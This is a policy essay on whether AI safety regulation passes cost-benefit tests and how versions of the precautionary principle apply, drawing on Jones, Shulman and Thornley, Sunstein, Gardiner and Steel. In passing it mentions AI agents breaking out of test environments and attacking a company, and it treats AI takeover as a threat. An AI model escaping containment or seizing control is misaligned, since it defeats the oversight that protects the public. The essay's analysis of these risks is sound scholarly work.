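American regulators value each death that a rule prevents at about $10 million. This sum, called the value of a statistical life, is based on what people pay for small reductions in risk. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die this year. The figure applies to small risks spread across many people, and most of us would spend far more to rescue a particular person.

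In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley describe two ways researchers estimate what people would pay to reduce their risk of death. Some ask people directly. Others infer it from behavior, such as how much people spend on smoke alarms or how much extra pay they get for servicing nuclear reactors. American agencies rely mainly on wage data. The estimates vary a good deal. For 2021, the Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

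### The break-even test

About 340 million people live in the United States. At $10 million each, the loss if all of them died would be $3,400 trillion. A rule breaks even when its cost equals that loss multiplied by the amount by which the rule lowers the chance of it:

required cut in the chance = cost ÷ (population × value of a statistical life)

One percent of US GDP is a little over $310 billion a year, according to Stanford University's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026). Dividing that by $3,400 trillion gives about 1 in 11,000. A one-off cost of $310 billion is therefore worth paying if it lowers the chance of everyone dying from 1 percent to 0.99 percent.

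| Total cost of the rule | Required cut in the chance that everyone dies | As a share of a 1 percent risk | As a share of a 0.1 percent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 in 34 million | 0.0003 percent | 0.003 percent |
| $10 billion | 1 in 340,000 | 0.03 percent | 0.3 percent |
| $310 billion (1 percent of GDP, once) | 1 in 11,000 | 0.9 percent | 9 percent |
| $3.1 trillion (1 percent of GDP, ten times) | 1 in 1,100 | 9 percent | 91 percent |
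| $10 trillion | 1 in 340 | 29 percent | Impossible |

The difference between a 1 percent and a 0.1 percent risk matters greatly for a rule that costs trillions of dollars, but hardly at all for a cheap one. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million should consider most of these costs too high, since eliminating the risk entirely would be worth only $3.4 billion.

To justify its cost, a rule must lower the chance of catastrophe by more if the catastrophe would kill fewer people. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave its 2 percent estimate for an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. If such an event killed exactly a tenth of Americans, a $310 billion rule would have to lower the chance by 1 in 1,100, or about a twentieth of the panel's estimate. Agencies also discount future benefits, because people prefer to have benefits sooner and could invest the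 money in the meantime. At 3 percent a year, a life saved in 2050 counts for about half as much as one saved today, which roughly doubles the required reduction.

### How much to spend on safety

The break-even test can rule out a bad bargain, but it does not give the best amount to spend. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, tried to calculate that amount. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from a typical person with income y, who spends x on reducing the risk of extinction and consumes the rest, c = y − x. The chance of extinction, δ(x), falls as x rises. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

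u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u is the wellbeing that comes from consumption, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts the future. At the best level of spending, one more dollar does as much good whether the person consumes it or spends it on safety:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the wellbeing lost by consuming a dollar less, and the right side is the fall in risk multiplied by the value of surviving. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing them by c × u′(c) turns the left side into x/c. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, x/c equals s/(1 − s), and the result is:

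s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones suggests a value of at least 0.01. At 0.01, spending 1 percent more would remove a ten-thousandth of the risk. He sets the risk at 1 percent. The value of life is $10 million divided by the average American's annual consumption of $56,000, or about 180. The product, 0.01 × 1% × 180, is 1.8 percent, and s is almost the same.

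In the baseline version of Jones's full model, the best level of safety spending is much higher, at 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Jones assumes there that the chance of extinction is 1 percent over ten years, that safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. The best share averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations.

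It is best to spend nothing when even the first dollar does more good as consumption. In the model, this happens roughly when

effectiveness × years of spending × willingness to pay < 1

Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, which is 0.5 in the baseline. Willingness to pay is what people would give to eliminate all the removable risk, which Jones puts at 60 percent of one year's GDP. With ten years of spending, the result is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile. If the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the result would be 0.3 and the best amount to spend would be zero.

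These figures are inconsistent, at least in the March 2025 version of the paper. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years costs 158 percent of one year's GDP and removes only part of the risk, yet removing all of the removable risk is worth only 60 percent. The model seems to weigh the value of people's lives against one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts for ten. If all ten years count as a cost, the factor of 10 drops out of the condition, the baseline result falls from 3 to 0.3, and the best amount to spend is zero. At a risk of 5 percent, the AI researchers' median estimate, the result is 1.5 and some spending is worthwhile again. The 1.8 percent figure is still right if it means a total of 1.8 percent of one year's income, not 1.8 percent every year.

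Jones's equation is still useful because it separates the three quantities that people need to argue about. But his high percentages are not a good reason to spend a tenth of the economy on AI safety, and his comparison with Covid-19 adds little support. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent, but Jones sees little sign that this was the right amount.

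### Faster growth and the risk of extinction

Jones's 2025 model assumes that companies will develop AI. Government funding for safety research can leave AI's benefits intact, while a rule that slows development sacrifices some of them. Suppose a rule makes the economy permanently 1 percent smaller than it would have been. The loss is $310 billion every year, which at a discount rate of 3 percent is worth about $10 trillion today. To justify that cost, the rule would have to lower the chance of everyone dying by 1 in 340, more than thirty times the reduction needed to justify a single payment of $310 billion.

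In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked what risk of extinction would be worth running for the sake of faster growth. He imagined that AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but brings a one-time chance of killing everyone. The acceptable chance depends on how much people gain from becoming richer:

- With logarithmic utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. People would then accept about a one in three chance of extinction.
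- With stronger risk aversion, each doubling adds much less than the one before. A family with three televisions gains little from a fourth, and would rather have more years in which to enjoy what it owns. The acceptable chance falls to about 2 percent or less.
- If AI also halves death rates by curing diseases such as cancer, even people with strong risk aversion would accept a chance of about 25 percent.

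The one in three figure is a reason to doubt logarithmic utility at such stakes, since few people would play Russian roulette with two bullets to become rich. The 25 percent figure is harder to dismiss, because someone who will probably die of cancer in ten years may sensibly prefer a gamble that could cure it. From a selfish point of view, it makes no difference whether cancer or AI kills them.

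One reply is that people care about more than their own survival, and extinction would also kill their children and everyone who might have remembered them. Another is that the gamble is only worth taking if there is no safer way to get the cures. If careful development would bring the same medicines a little later at a much lower risk, people should compare the two paths, and the main question becomes how many people would die because of the delay. The 25 percent figure is therefore a much weaker argument against testing AI first than against giving it up for good.

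### Without counting future generations

Some advocates of AI safety argue from the enormous number of people who might live in the future. If humanity dies out, none of them will exist, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction seems worth almost any sacrifice. Longtermists, who are especially concerned with the distant future, often argue this way.

Shulman and Thornley think the argument from the value of future generations would justify more than a democracy could act on, such as digging self-sufficient colonies deep underground and cutting Social Security and medical care to pay for them. Many people also reject the premise that it would be a great moral loss if future generations never existed. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments don't need that premise, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, even if only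 people alive today matter.

"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of three risks over the next hundred years: 10 percent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 percent for an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic, and 5 percent for a full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is at least 17 percent a century, or about 1.85 percent a decade if it stays constant. The paper defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and the world population is projected to stay under 9 billion during the next decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in that decade is therefore about 1 percent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

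They propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, including vaccine prototypes, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They assume that it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, and then calculate its value with cautious figures:

1. Each American's chance of dying falls by 0.055 percentage points, because a catastrophe kills at least five people in nine.
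2. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.

About 80 percent of the benefits, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive today, which is enough to justify the package's cost without counting future people. With figures that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, including a 0.5-percentage-point reduction in risk, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

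This is a good argument for preparing for catastrophes, but only a small part of it concerns AI. Shulman and Thornley's package includes up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest is for protection against pandemics. They think the pandemic measures would be worth their cost even if the only danger were another disease like Covid-19, so the package's high return is not evidence that the AI measures would work. By the same cautious calculation, spending $10 billion on AI would break even if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

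The argument also gives little support to a slowdown. Shulman and Thornley list very cautious regulation of technology as one of the burdens a strongly longtermist policy would impose, because people would miss out on cures and other inventions. A slowdown could still pass a cost-benefit test, but its supporters would have to count those losses.

### Does a value drawn from small risks apply to extinction?

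The standard value of a statistical life is estimated from people who accept higher pay for jobs with a risk of death of around 1 in 10,000, a far smaller risk than the death of everyone. Multiplying that value by larger risks implies that an average American would pay $100,000, more than GDP per person, to avoid a 1 percent chance of death, and $1 million to avoid a 10 percent chance. Most people don't have $1 million, so the standard value exaggerates what people could pay for large reductions in risk.

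But the break-even test mostly concerns small reductions in risk, even when the total risk is large. A cost of $310 billion is about $910 per American to reduce the risk by 1 in 11,000. Researchers derive the $10 million figure from very similar choices. The objection matters for policies that cost trillions and are meant to reduce the risk by several percentage points.

The standard value of a statistical life may also be too low. It measures what people would pay to make themselves safer, but nobody would accept $10 million for certain death. If people have a right not to have a company expose them to danger, the relevant sum is what they would demand to accept it, which can be far higher than what they could pay to avoid it. Wage studies also leave out what people would pay to save their families and their country. Shulman and Thornley add that deaths from a nuclear winter or an engineered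 plague should, they think, count for more than accidental deaths because they are worse ways to die. They cite British and American agencies that have recommended the same for cancer deaths, for the same reason.

The case for their package is weaker if officials use the standards that researchers often apply to medical treatment. At $100,000 for each year of healthy life, the cautious estimate of the package's benefits is $412 billion, barely more than it costs. At the older standard of $50,000, the benefits would be half as large and the whole package would cost more than it was worth, though some of its parts might still pass. A measure that passes a cost-benefit test is better than doing nothing, but it may not be the best use of the money, because other programs, such as protecting children in poor countries from malaria, can save lives more cheaply.

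### Nobody has measured effectiveness

A larger problem is that the figures for effectiveness are guesses. Jones assumes, without data, that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Shulman and Thornley estimate that their package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. To make this plausible, they ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That may be true, but imagining these worlds provides no evidence for it.

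The two guesses are also far apart. On Jones's baseline assumptions, $400 billion would lower the chance of extinction by less than 0.005 percentage points, which is too little to break even. Shulman and Thornley's minimum reduction is more than twenty times as large. The comparison is rough because their package also covers pandemics and nuclear war, but the gap is large enough to determine whether the spending is a bad investment or an excellent one. Both works put the total risk at between 1 and 2 percent a decade, so they disagree much more about how far spending can reduce the risk than about how large it is.

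Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, questioned 24 American specialists over three rounds about 11 kinds of legal and policy measure. The specialists showed limited optimism overall, though they answered in early 2025, before AI agents had attacked a company and before several states' safety laws took effect. A rule can also become less effective over time. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models what happens after one developer has demonstrated a dangerous capability. Copying it gets cheaper, so more and more people have a reason to acquire it, including people the authorities would never allow to have it. A rule that binds five companies this year may therefore cover only a fraction of the danger in five years.

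Researchers can at least ask experts how effective safeguards would be. A survey by MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines one scenario in which governments and organisations add no new safeguards against AI risks and another in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The difference between experts' estimates for the two scenarios is an estimate of what the safeguards would achieve, which is what legislators need to know. It would still be a matter of judgement, but it would come from many people.

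The best reply to this problem is that cheap rules can justify their cost even if they prevent very few catastrophes. Suppose mandatory testing costs $1 billion a year for ten years, and the chance that AI kills everyone in that time is 1 percent. Testing would justify its cost if it prevented one in 3,400 of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Someone can believe it would do that well even if they think most dangerous models would pass the tests and some developers would evade them. A $3 trillion measure would have to prevent one in eleven, and the same person has no comparable reason to believe it would.

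### Pascal's mugging

Suppose a stranger asks you for $10 and promises in return to use magic powers to give a trillion people happy lives. You are almost sure he is lying, but if there is a one in a billion chance that he is telling the truth, your $10 would buy a thousand happy lives on average, which seems well worth the money. If you hesitate, he can promise a larger number. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that the hope of an infinite reward in heaven makes it reasonable to believe in God.

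Critics such as Howard, in *Apocalyptomania*, object that if we treat extinction from AI as an infinite loss, it outweighs everything else however unlikely it is, so no promised benefit could justify developing AI. If the case for regulation relied on this reasoning, it would be a bad case. It would also justify banning almost any new technology, since somebody can always imagine a way for it to end the world.

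In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, however, the loss is finite. The deaths of all Americans would count as a loss of $3,400 trillion, so eliminating a one-in-a-trillion chance of that would be worth $3,400, too little to justify hiring an inspector. Howard's objection has more force against longtermists. If 10 million billion people could live in the future and each life counts for $10 million, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would be worth $100 billion. Shulman and Thornley leave future people out of their analysis partly to avoid such results.

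Defenders of regulation can also point out, correctly, that even the superforecasters' estimate of the danger was not tiny. But a rule's value depends on how much it reduces the danger, and that reduction can be tiny. A rule that costs $100 million needs to lower the probability of catastrophe by only 1 in 34 million to justify its cost, and nobody can tell whether a new reporting form lowers the probability by that much or raises it by the same amount.

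A precaution can be worthwhile even if it is very unlikely to make a difference. A seat belt is very unlikely to save your life on a particular journey, but wearing one is sensible because we know from crash records that seat belts work. We have no such records for rules on AI. Supporters of a low-cost rule should therefore explain how it would prevent a catastrophe, for example by giving officials a test result that would lead them to stop a release. If they can't, the low break-even figure is only weak support for the rule.

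### Risks that a rule creates

A rule can reduce some dangers while making others worse, so the break-even test should use the net change in risk. Suppose a strict licensing law costs $1 billion and lowers the chance that an American system kills everyone by 1 in 2,000. It would easily pass the test if that were its only effect. But if it also lets less careful developers abroad take the lead, and raises the chance that their systems kill everyone by 1 in 1,500, the total risk rises by 1 in 6,000. The expected loss to Americans from that increase is over $560 billion, hundreds of times what the law costs to run.

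Abraham, Kavner and Moon model competition between countries to develop AI in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a study for RAND, an American research organisation. In the model, each country decides whether to speed up development by weighing the advantage of being first against the risks. If the advantage looks large enough, a country may speed up even though it considers the technology dangerous.

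Slower growth could be dangerous in another way. Jones discusses work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who suggest that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face serious risks but not yet rich enough to spend adequately on reducing them. If so, faster growth might be safer, because it would get us through this period sooner. But this depends on people spending their new wealth on safety, and on safety work keeping up with the technology, which Amodei fears won't happen.

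Opponents of regulation also need evidence for their own claims. If they dismiss an estimated 2 percent chance of catastrophe because nobody can verify it, they can't then rely on an equally unverified chance that China will overtake the United States. A two-year halt would also risk helping a rival much more than a requirement to publish safety procedures would.

### Disasters short of extinction

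Part of the case for regulation does not depend on the risk of extinction. *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, a RAND study by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger published in October 2025, considers what must be true for measures against AI risks to be worth their cost. Jackson and Frelinger treat prevention, mitigation and response as separate approaches. Using past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters as models, they describe plausible AI incidents that would cost from millions of dollars to billions or more.

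The same kind of test works for property damage. If the swarm attack that Amodei fears would do $300 billion of damage, a preventive rule that costs $1 billion breaks even when it lowers the chance of the attack by a third of a percentage point. A response plan can be worth its cost even if it doesn't make the attack less likely. If the chance of the attack is 5 percent, a plan for restoring computer systems is worth $7.5 billion if it would halve the damage. The plan would also help with computer failures that have other causes, so its value depends less on predicting how AI will behave.

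In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that many AI accidents, even if none came close to a national catastrophe, could together cancel out AI's benefits. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that accidents are inevitable in complicated systems whose parts depend closely on one another, because nobody can foresee how separate failures will combine. On this view, a country that adopts AI later but handles accidents better could end up ahead of one that adopted it first. Safety rules would then bring an economic gain that opponents leave out when they count only the burden on developers.

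A cost-benefit analysis should credit a rule only with preventing harm that companies would not have prevented anyway. Estimates of that harm will be uncertain at first, but smaller accidents happen often enough for insurers and regulators to compare their estimates with the actual harm and drop a rule that isn't working. They could never do this with a rule meant to prevent extinction.

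## The precautionary principle

Cost-benefit analysis needs an estimate of how much a rule would reduce the danger, and for AI nobody has a reliable one. Supporters of regulation can appeal instead to the precautionary principle, a family of rules for dealing with serious harms before science has confirmed them. The principle became established in environmental and health policy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses asbestos to illustrate the kind of harm it should prevent. Regulators disregarded the danger to people's lungs because it was unproven, and by the time it was proven, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

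Suppose a company wants to train a model with ten times the computing power it used for its last one. Only some versions of the precautionary principle count against this.

### Three versions

Under Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992, a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". If legislators applied this principle to AI, a company could not avoid a testing requirement by pointing out that experts disagree about the danger. But legislators would still need to show that the requirement was cost-effective, and they could also decide to let the company train its model.

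A stricter version dates from 1998, when about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at the Wingspread conference. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out a risky activity, not on the public. Under this version, the company would have to show that its training run was safe before starting it. It would not need to be certain, but it would have to meet some standard of proof, and the outcome would depend largely on which standard was chosen. Judging by METR's review, Anthropic would pass if it only had to show that the risk was probably low, but fail if it had to confidently rule out misalignment.

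The company also can't prove that a new model is safe before training it, because the model doesn't exist yet. At that stage, it can only test its earlier models and show how it would contain the new one. It would have to prove the finished model safe later, before release.

Still, this version gives companies a good reason to look for dangers. If a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, its maker may prefer not to know about its risks. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends shifting the burden of proof partly because doing so requires companies to research the risks of their products.

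The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out a more moderate version. Officials start with the fullest scientific evaluation possible, then compare the benefits and drawbacks of acting with those of not acting. They may give health more weight than money. Their measures must be proportional to the chosen level of protection, treat comparable cases alike, and not aim at zero risk. Officials must review the measures as the science develops. The Commission accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response, but it is not always a proportional one.

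A regulator who followed this version of the principle would probably let the company train its model if containment and testing gave enough protection, and would set the same terms for the company's rivals. It could forbid the training if no milder measure would be enough. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, European consumers normally have to show that a product is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. The Commission would let officials shift the burden of proof to the producer for other products, but only case by case. A frontier model is a good candidate because buyers can't judge its dangers by looking at it, just as they can't with a pill.

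The European Union's AI Act belongs to the precautionary tradition. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that such frameworks suit older kinds of AI better than large language models, and recommends regulating specific applications case by case. But a general-purpose model has too many applications for regulators to cover them all. Rules about applications would also do little about agents that break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did in 2026.

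### Sunstein's objection

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) makes the best-known criticism of the strict version of the principle, which is that it "leads in no direction at all". Every option creates some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against creating risks forbids every option.

Officials might stop a training run because the model could help someone make a biological weapon. But without the model, researchers might not find a vaccine in time for the next pandemic, or a less careful developer abroad might take the lead. If officials must avoid every possible risk to life, they can neither allow the training nor forbid it.

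Sunstein suspects that people overlook this because they hate losses more than they enjoy gains, as Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas programme, explains. If a virus designed by an AI system killed people, everyone would know the cause, but deaths that happen because nobody invented a drug look like bad luck.

The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* criticizes a strong version of the precautionary principle that is not limited to serious or irreversible damage. Defenders reply that few people hold this version, and most versions do have that limit. If only serious threats count, a small risk from a regulation is no reason to reject it. This reply is less helpful for AI, because opponents of regulation also warn that it could lead to serious harm, such as a pandemic without a vaccine.

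Sunstein also objects that weak versions like Rio's are trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. But some people in the AI debate come close to demanding it. In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel wants governments to prioritize existential risk when someone has shown that the danger is large enough. If he means that scientists must first establish how large it is, he disagrees with the Rio version, which is therefore not trivial.

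### Two repairs

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would use the principle only in a limited set of cases. Gardiner (2004) borrows from John Rawls, who described when it makes sense to follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In its full form, Gardiner's proposal has four conditions:

1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
2. The people who decide care relatively little about the gains they give up by playing safe.
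3. The options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic and not merely imaginable.

Gardiner applied the idea to climate change. Economists had estimated that stabilising emissions would cost about 2 percent of world output. One of them, Thomas Schelling, calculated that Americans would double their income by 2062 instead of 2060 with a permanent loss of that size. Gardiner argued that we care little about such a loss compared with a possible catastrophe.

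Gardiner's conditions avoid the contradiction because officials no longer have to avoid every risk. But Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the conditions achieve this by selecting easy cases. Whatever rule they normally follow, almost anyone would accept a precaution that is sure to prevent a catastrophe and has almost no drawbacks. Such cases give no guidance for harder ones. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner has captured even the central cases, and finds better examples of precaution in the varied practices of navigation.

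Steel prefers a version of the principle that officials can adjust. They complete a sentence of the form "if there is this much evidence of this much harm, take this precaution", subject to two conditions. Consistency requires that the completed sentence not also count against the precaution. Efficiency requires officials to choose the least costly precaution that meets the consistency condition.

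Under one version of the precautionary principle, no one should make a decision that could possibly lead to mass death. This rules out training the next AI model, but it also rules out banning it, since the ban could possibly prevent the model from helping to develop a vaccine that would save millions of lives. Because the principle rules out both options, it is inconsistent and can't be used to justify a ban.

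Officials could adopt a version of the principle that requires more evidence: "if tests or incidents suggest that an activity could lead to mass death, put safeguards on it." The break-outs of 2026 and Anthropic's biology trials provide some evidence of that kind about frontier models. Nothing comparable suggests that a month of safety testing could lead to mass death, so this rule supports testing without also counting against it. A ten-year ban is harder to defend, because there is some evidence that it could also lead to a great many deaths. Tens of millions of people die of disease every year, and researchers already use AI to develop vaccines.

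Steel's method limits officials' freedom to pick whatever standard of evidence gives the answer they want. Officials first decide how much safety they want, then use the least demanding standard of evidence that does not produce a contradiction.

### Does catastrophe meet Gardiner's conditions?

Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are unreliable enough to meet Gardiner's first condition for precaution. AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely after months of debate. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize such estimates to argue against restrictions on AI. If their criticism is right, it helps to establish Gardiner's condition.

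Oddly, though, better forecasts could weaken the case. If trusted forecasters put the chance of extinction at 2 percent, Gardiner's principle would no longer apply, even though the danger would be no smaller. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) suggests avoiding this problem by basing precaution on a reluctance to take risks rather than a dislike of unknown odds, since people can be reluctant to take risks even when they know the odds.

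Mass death is clearly unacceptable, but whether it is a realistic threat depends on how much evidence one wants. A threat can be realistic without being probable if there is good reason to think it could happen. AI agents have broken out of their test environments, but nobody has seen one that people were unable to stop. An engineered pandemic is easier to accept as realistic than an AI takeover because natural pandemics have killed millions. Someone who demands evidence for every step will reject both threats, but under that standard, governments could not act on most new dangers until they had caused harm.

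The condition about gains is in dispute. AI might bring new medicines, much faster growth and protection from other disasters, and those gains are hard to compare with Schelling's 2 percent. If AI raised economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, a two-year delay would leave people about 14 percent poorer in each later year of the boom than they would have been otherwise. They would still become rich eventually, but patients who died during the delay would never get the new medicines.

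Three law professors, Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, favour precaution even if the gains are enormous. They give four reasons:

- **Regulation is not a ban.** Many of the gains also come with harms, such as growth that puts people out of work. This is a fair defence of testing or licensing, but it does not help supporters of a ban, and a cure for cancer would be worth having even if other uses of AI cost jobs.
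- **Human life is already extremely valuable.** People would also keep inventing things without highly capable AI. This is persuasive about extinction, which would end everything we now enjoy. It is less persuasive to someone with a terminal illness, who might accept the gamble that Jones describes for the sake of a cure.
- **Governments could relax the rules in an emergency.** If an asteroid or an exceptionally deadly pandemic threatened us, they could let developers go faster. But a pandemic can spread around the world in weeks, and a model that could help might take years to build. Arbel and colleagues reply that being slightly better prepared for uncertain threats cannot justify having no rules at all, which is true but again supports only moderate rules.
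- **We have a duty to err on the side of caution.** Future generations can speed up if they think we were too careful, but nobody can undo extinction. That difference matters a great deal, though people who die while waiting can't undo the delay either.

Whether AI regulation meets the condition depends on how much people would give up, which varies with the measure. They would give up little for a few months of testing but could give up a great deal under a ban lasting decades. Such a ban would meet the condition only if some outcomes are so bad that no gain can make up for them, as Jonathan Aldred has suggested in interpreting Gardiner.

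Read strictly, Gardiner's conditions support neither safety tests nor a ban. Precaution is supposed to guarantee an outcome that people can accept. Measures that sacrifice little, such as safety tests, don't guarantee this. Tests can miss a dangerous model, so the worst case with testing is as bad as the worst case without it. A ban that every country obeyed would come closer to a guarantee but would sacrifice far more.

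Supporters of testing can reasonably answer that a precaution only has to make catastrophe less likely. But if testing can't guarantee that it will prevent catastrophe, they need evidence that it lowers the risk, and this is one of the hard cases for which Steel finds Gardiner's conditions unhelpful.

### Does job loss meet them?

Job loss also meets the first condition, at least over the long run, because Amodei's and Berger's forecasts differ widely and neither is based on a tested model. The threat is realistic too, since employers already seem to be hiring fewer young people for some jobs exposed to AI.

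A precautionary argument against AI based on job loss fails the other two conditions. Cheaper and better services matter to the people who would have to do without them, including many workers. Losing a job can be terrible, but most people eventually find another, and governments can replace much of the lost income in the meantime. If a government does too little at first, it can raise benefits later.

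The precautionary principle is harder to apply to a permanent loss of most paid work. Suppose AI can do almost everything better and more cheaply than people, and four in five adults never find paid work again. This would be unacceptable if a few owners kept nearly everything AI produced. It could be acceptable if everyone received a good share, though many people would miss the sense of purpose that work gave them.

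If employers and governments no longer needed people's work, the harm might also be irreversible. Workers can strike today because employers need them, and governments protect workers' incomes partly because they depend on the taxes. Without that dependence, people who own no property might have no means of forcing a change. The lasting harm would be their loss of power, which a later increase in benefits would not repair. That outcome meets the condition of irreversibility, which ordinary job loss does not.

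This possibility is uncertain in much the same way as an AI takeover. For both, there are early signs and a plausible explanation of how they could happen, but no evidence of the final stage. Anyone who accepts a takeover as realistic on that basis should take this possibility seriously too.

But stopping AI would be a poor precaution against it, because people would give up the output that could support everyone without work. Governments could instead pass laws now that give every citizen a share in AI companies, or that raise taxes and benefits automatically as wages fall. Like the unemployment support in Wyden's bill, the automatic measures would cost little unless people needed them. By Steel's efficiency condition, these measures are better than a limit on development as long as they protect people equally well. A limit would be easier to defend if there were good reason to think powerful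 owners would get such laws repealed before people needed them.

### Are states already obliged to act?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already requires governments to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They claim that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so scientific uncertainty does not excuse a state from acting. They combine this with the right to life, which they argue obliges states under human rights law to take active steps to protect people. Together, the principle and the right would oblige states to regulate AI before anyone knows how likely extinction is.

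The European Commission declared in 2000 that precaution had become a full-fledged principle of international law, but this is disputable. The Commission was also defending Europe's right to set stricter standards than international ones, and much of its evidence came from environmental agreements, such as those on climate change and biodiversity. The Rio Declaration also concerns the environment, and it asks states to apply precaution only "according to their capabilities". A court would have to extend the principle a long way to apply it to AI.

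Druzin and colleagues also rely on general agreement that the risk of extinction is not zero. That threshold is too low because a ban also has a nonzero chance of leading to extinction, for example by leaving us helpless against a pandemic, so Sunstein's objection would apply again. The argument would be better if it required credible evidence of how the harm could happen.

The right to life may be the more useful part of the case. If a government has good reason to believe that a company is endangering its citizens, it arguably has a duty to investigate, whatever the status of the precautionary principle. But the duty would leave the government a wide choice of measures. A state that required independent audits could claim to have complied, so this is mainly an argument against doing nothing. The duty would also be difficult to enforce against a powerful state that refused to comply.

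### The case against regulating for existential risk

In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat*, McGinnis (2022) considers the case against regulating AI to prevent existential harm overwhelming. He argues that the dangers are neither imminent nor probable, and that regulators would hold back useful work because they cannot tell which lines of research are dangerous. He adds that national rules might give rogue states an advantage, and that international rules would fail because nobody could verify that a country had stopped forbidden research. He would instead subsidise the development of safe AI, which he says would also teach us more about the dangers.

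Calling the dangers remote was easier in 2022, before AI agents had attacked a company. Regulators also don't have to predict which research is dangerous if they can test the resulting models, although METR's doubts about current testing methods suggest that they would miss some problems.

Verification is a more serious difficulty. Arbel and colleagues point out that training a large model takes a great deal of computing power, while people can run a finished one on a home computer without leaving a trace. Inspectors therefore have some chance of detecting a forbidden training run, but much less of detecting small-scale research or private use. The difficulty of verification is a stronger objection to banning certain kinds of research than to requiring tests for the largest models.

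Subsidies can be combined with regulation, and Arbel and colleagues want both. They argue that companies have much less reason to pay for safety research than for better products. Public money could correct that, but it would not stop a developer from releasing a model that had failed its tests.

Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, warns against what a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency called "Ready! Fire! Aim!" rule-making, in which officials adopt a solution before they understand the problem. He complains that proposals such as a licensing system for advanced AI lack evidence that a problem exists or that the remedy would work.

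He is right to ask for evidence about the remedy, as should anyone who accepts the Commission's version of the principle. His demand for evidence of the problem is reasonable for harms such as those from biased hiring software, because they show up in records and courts can compensate the victims. For a catastrophe, complete evidence might come only from the catastrophe itself. Regulators can instead ask for evidence that the early steps toward one are possible, which tests and incident reports provide.

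Steel also makes a historical argument, summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He examined cases that critics had cited as excessive precaution and found that governments had often not regulated at all. When they did regulate, the measures were mostly limited and easy to reverse, such as an American warning label on products containing saccharin. Delays in responding to real dangers had often done serious and lasting harm. He concludes that governments are more inclined to act too late than too early, because the companies that gain from delay are influential and the victims are often far away or not yet born.

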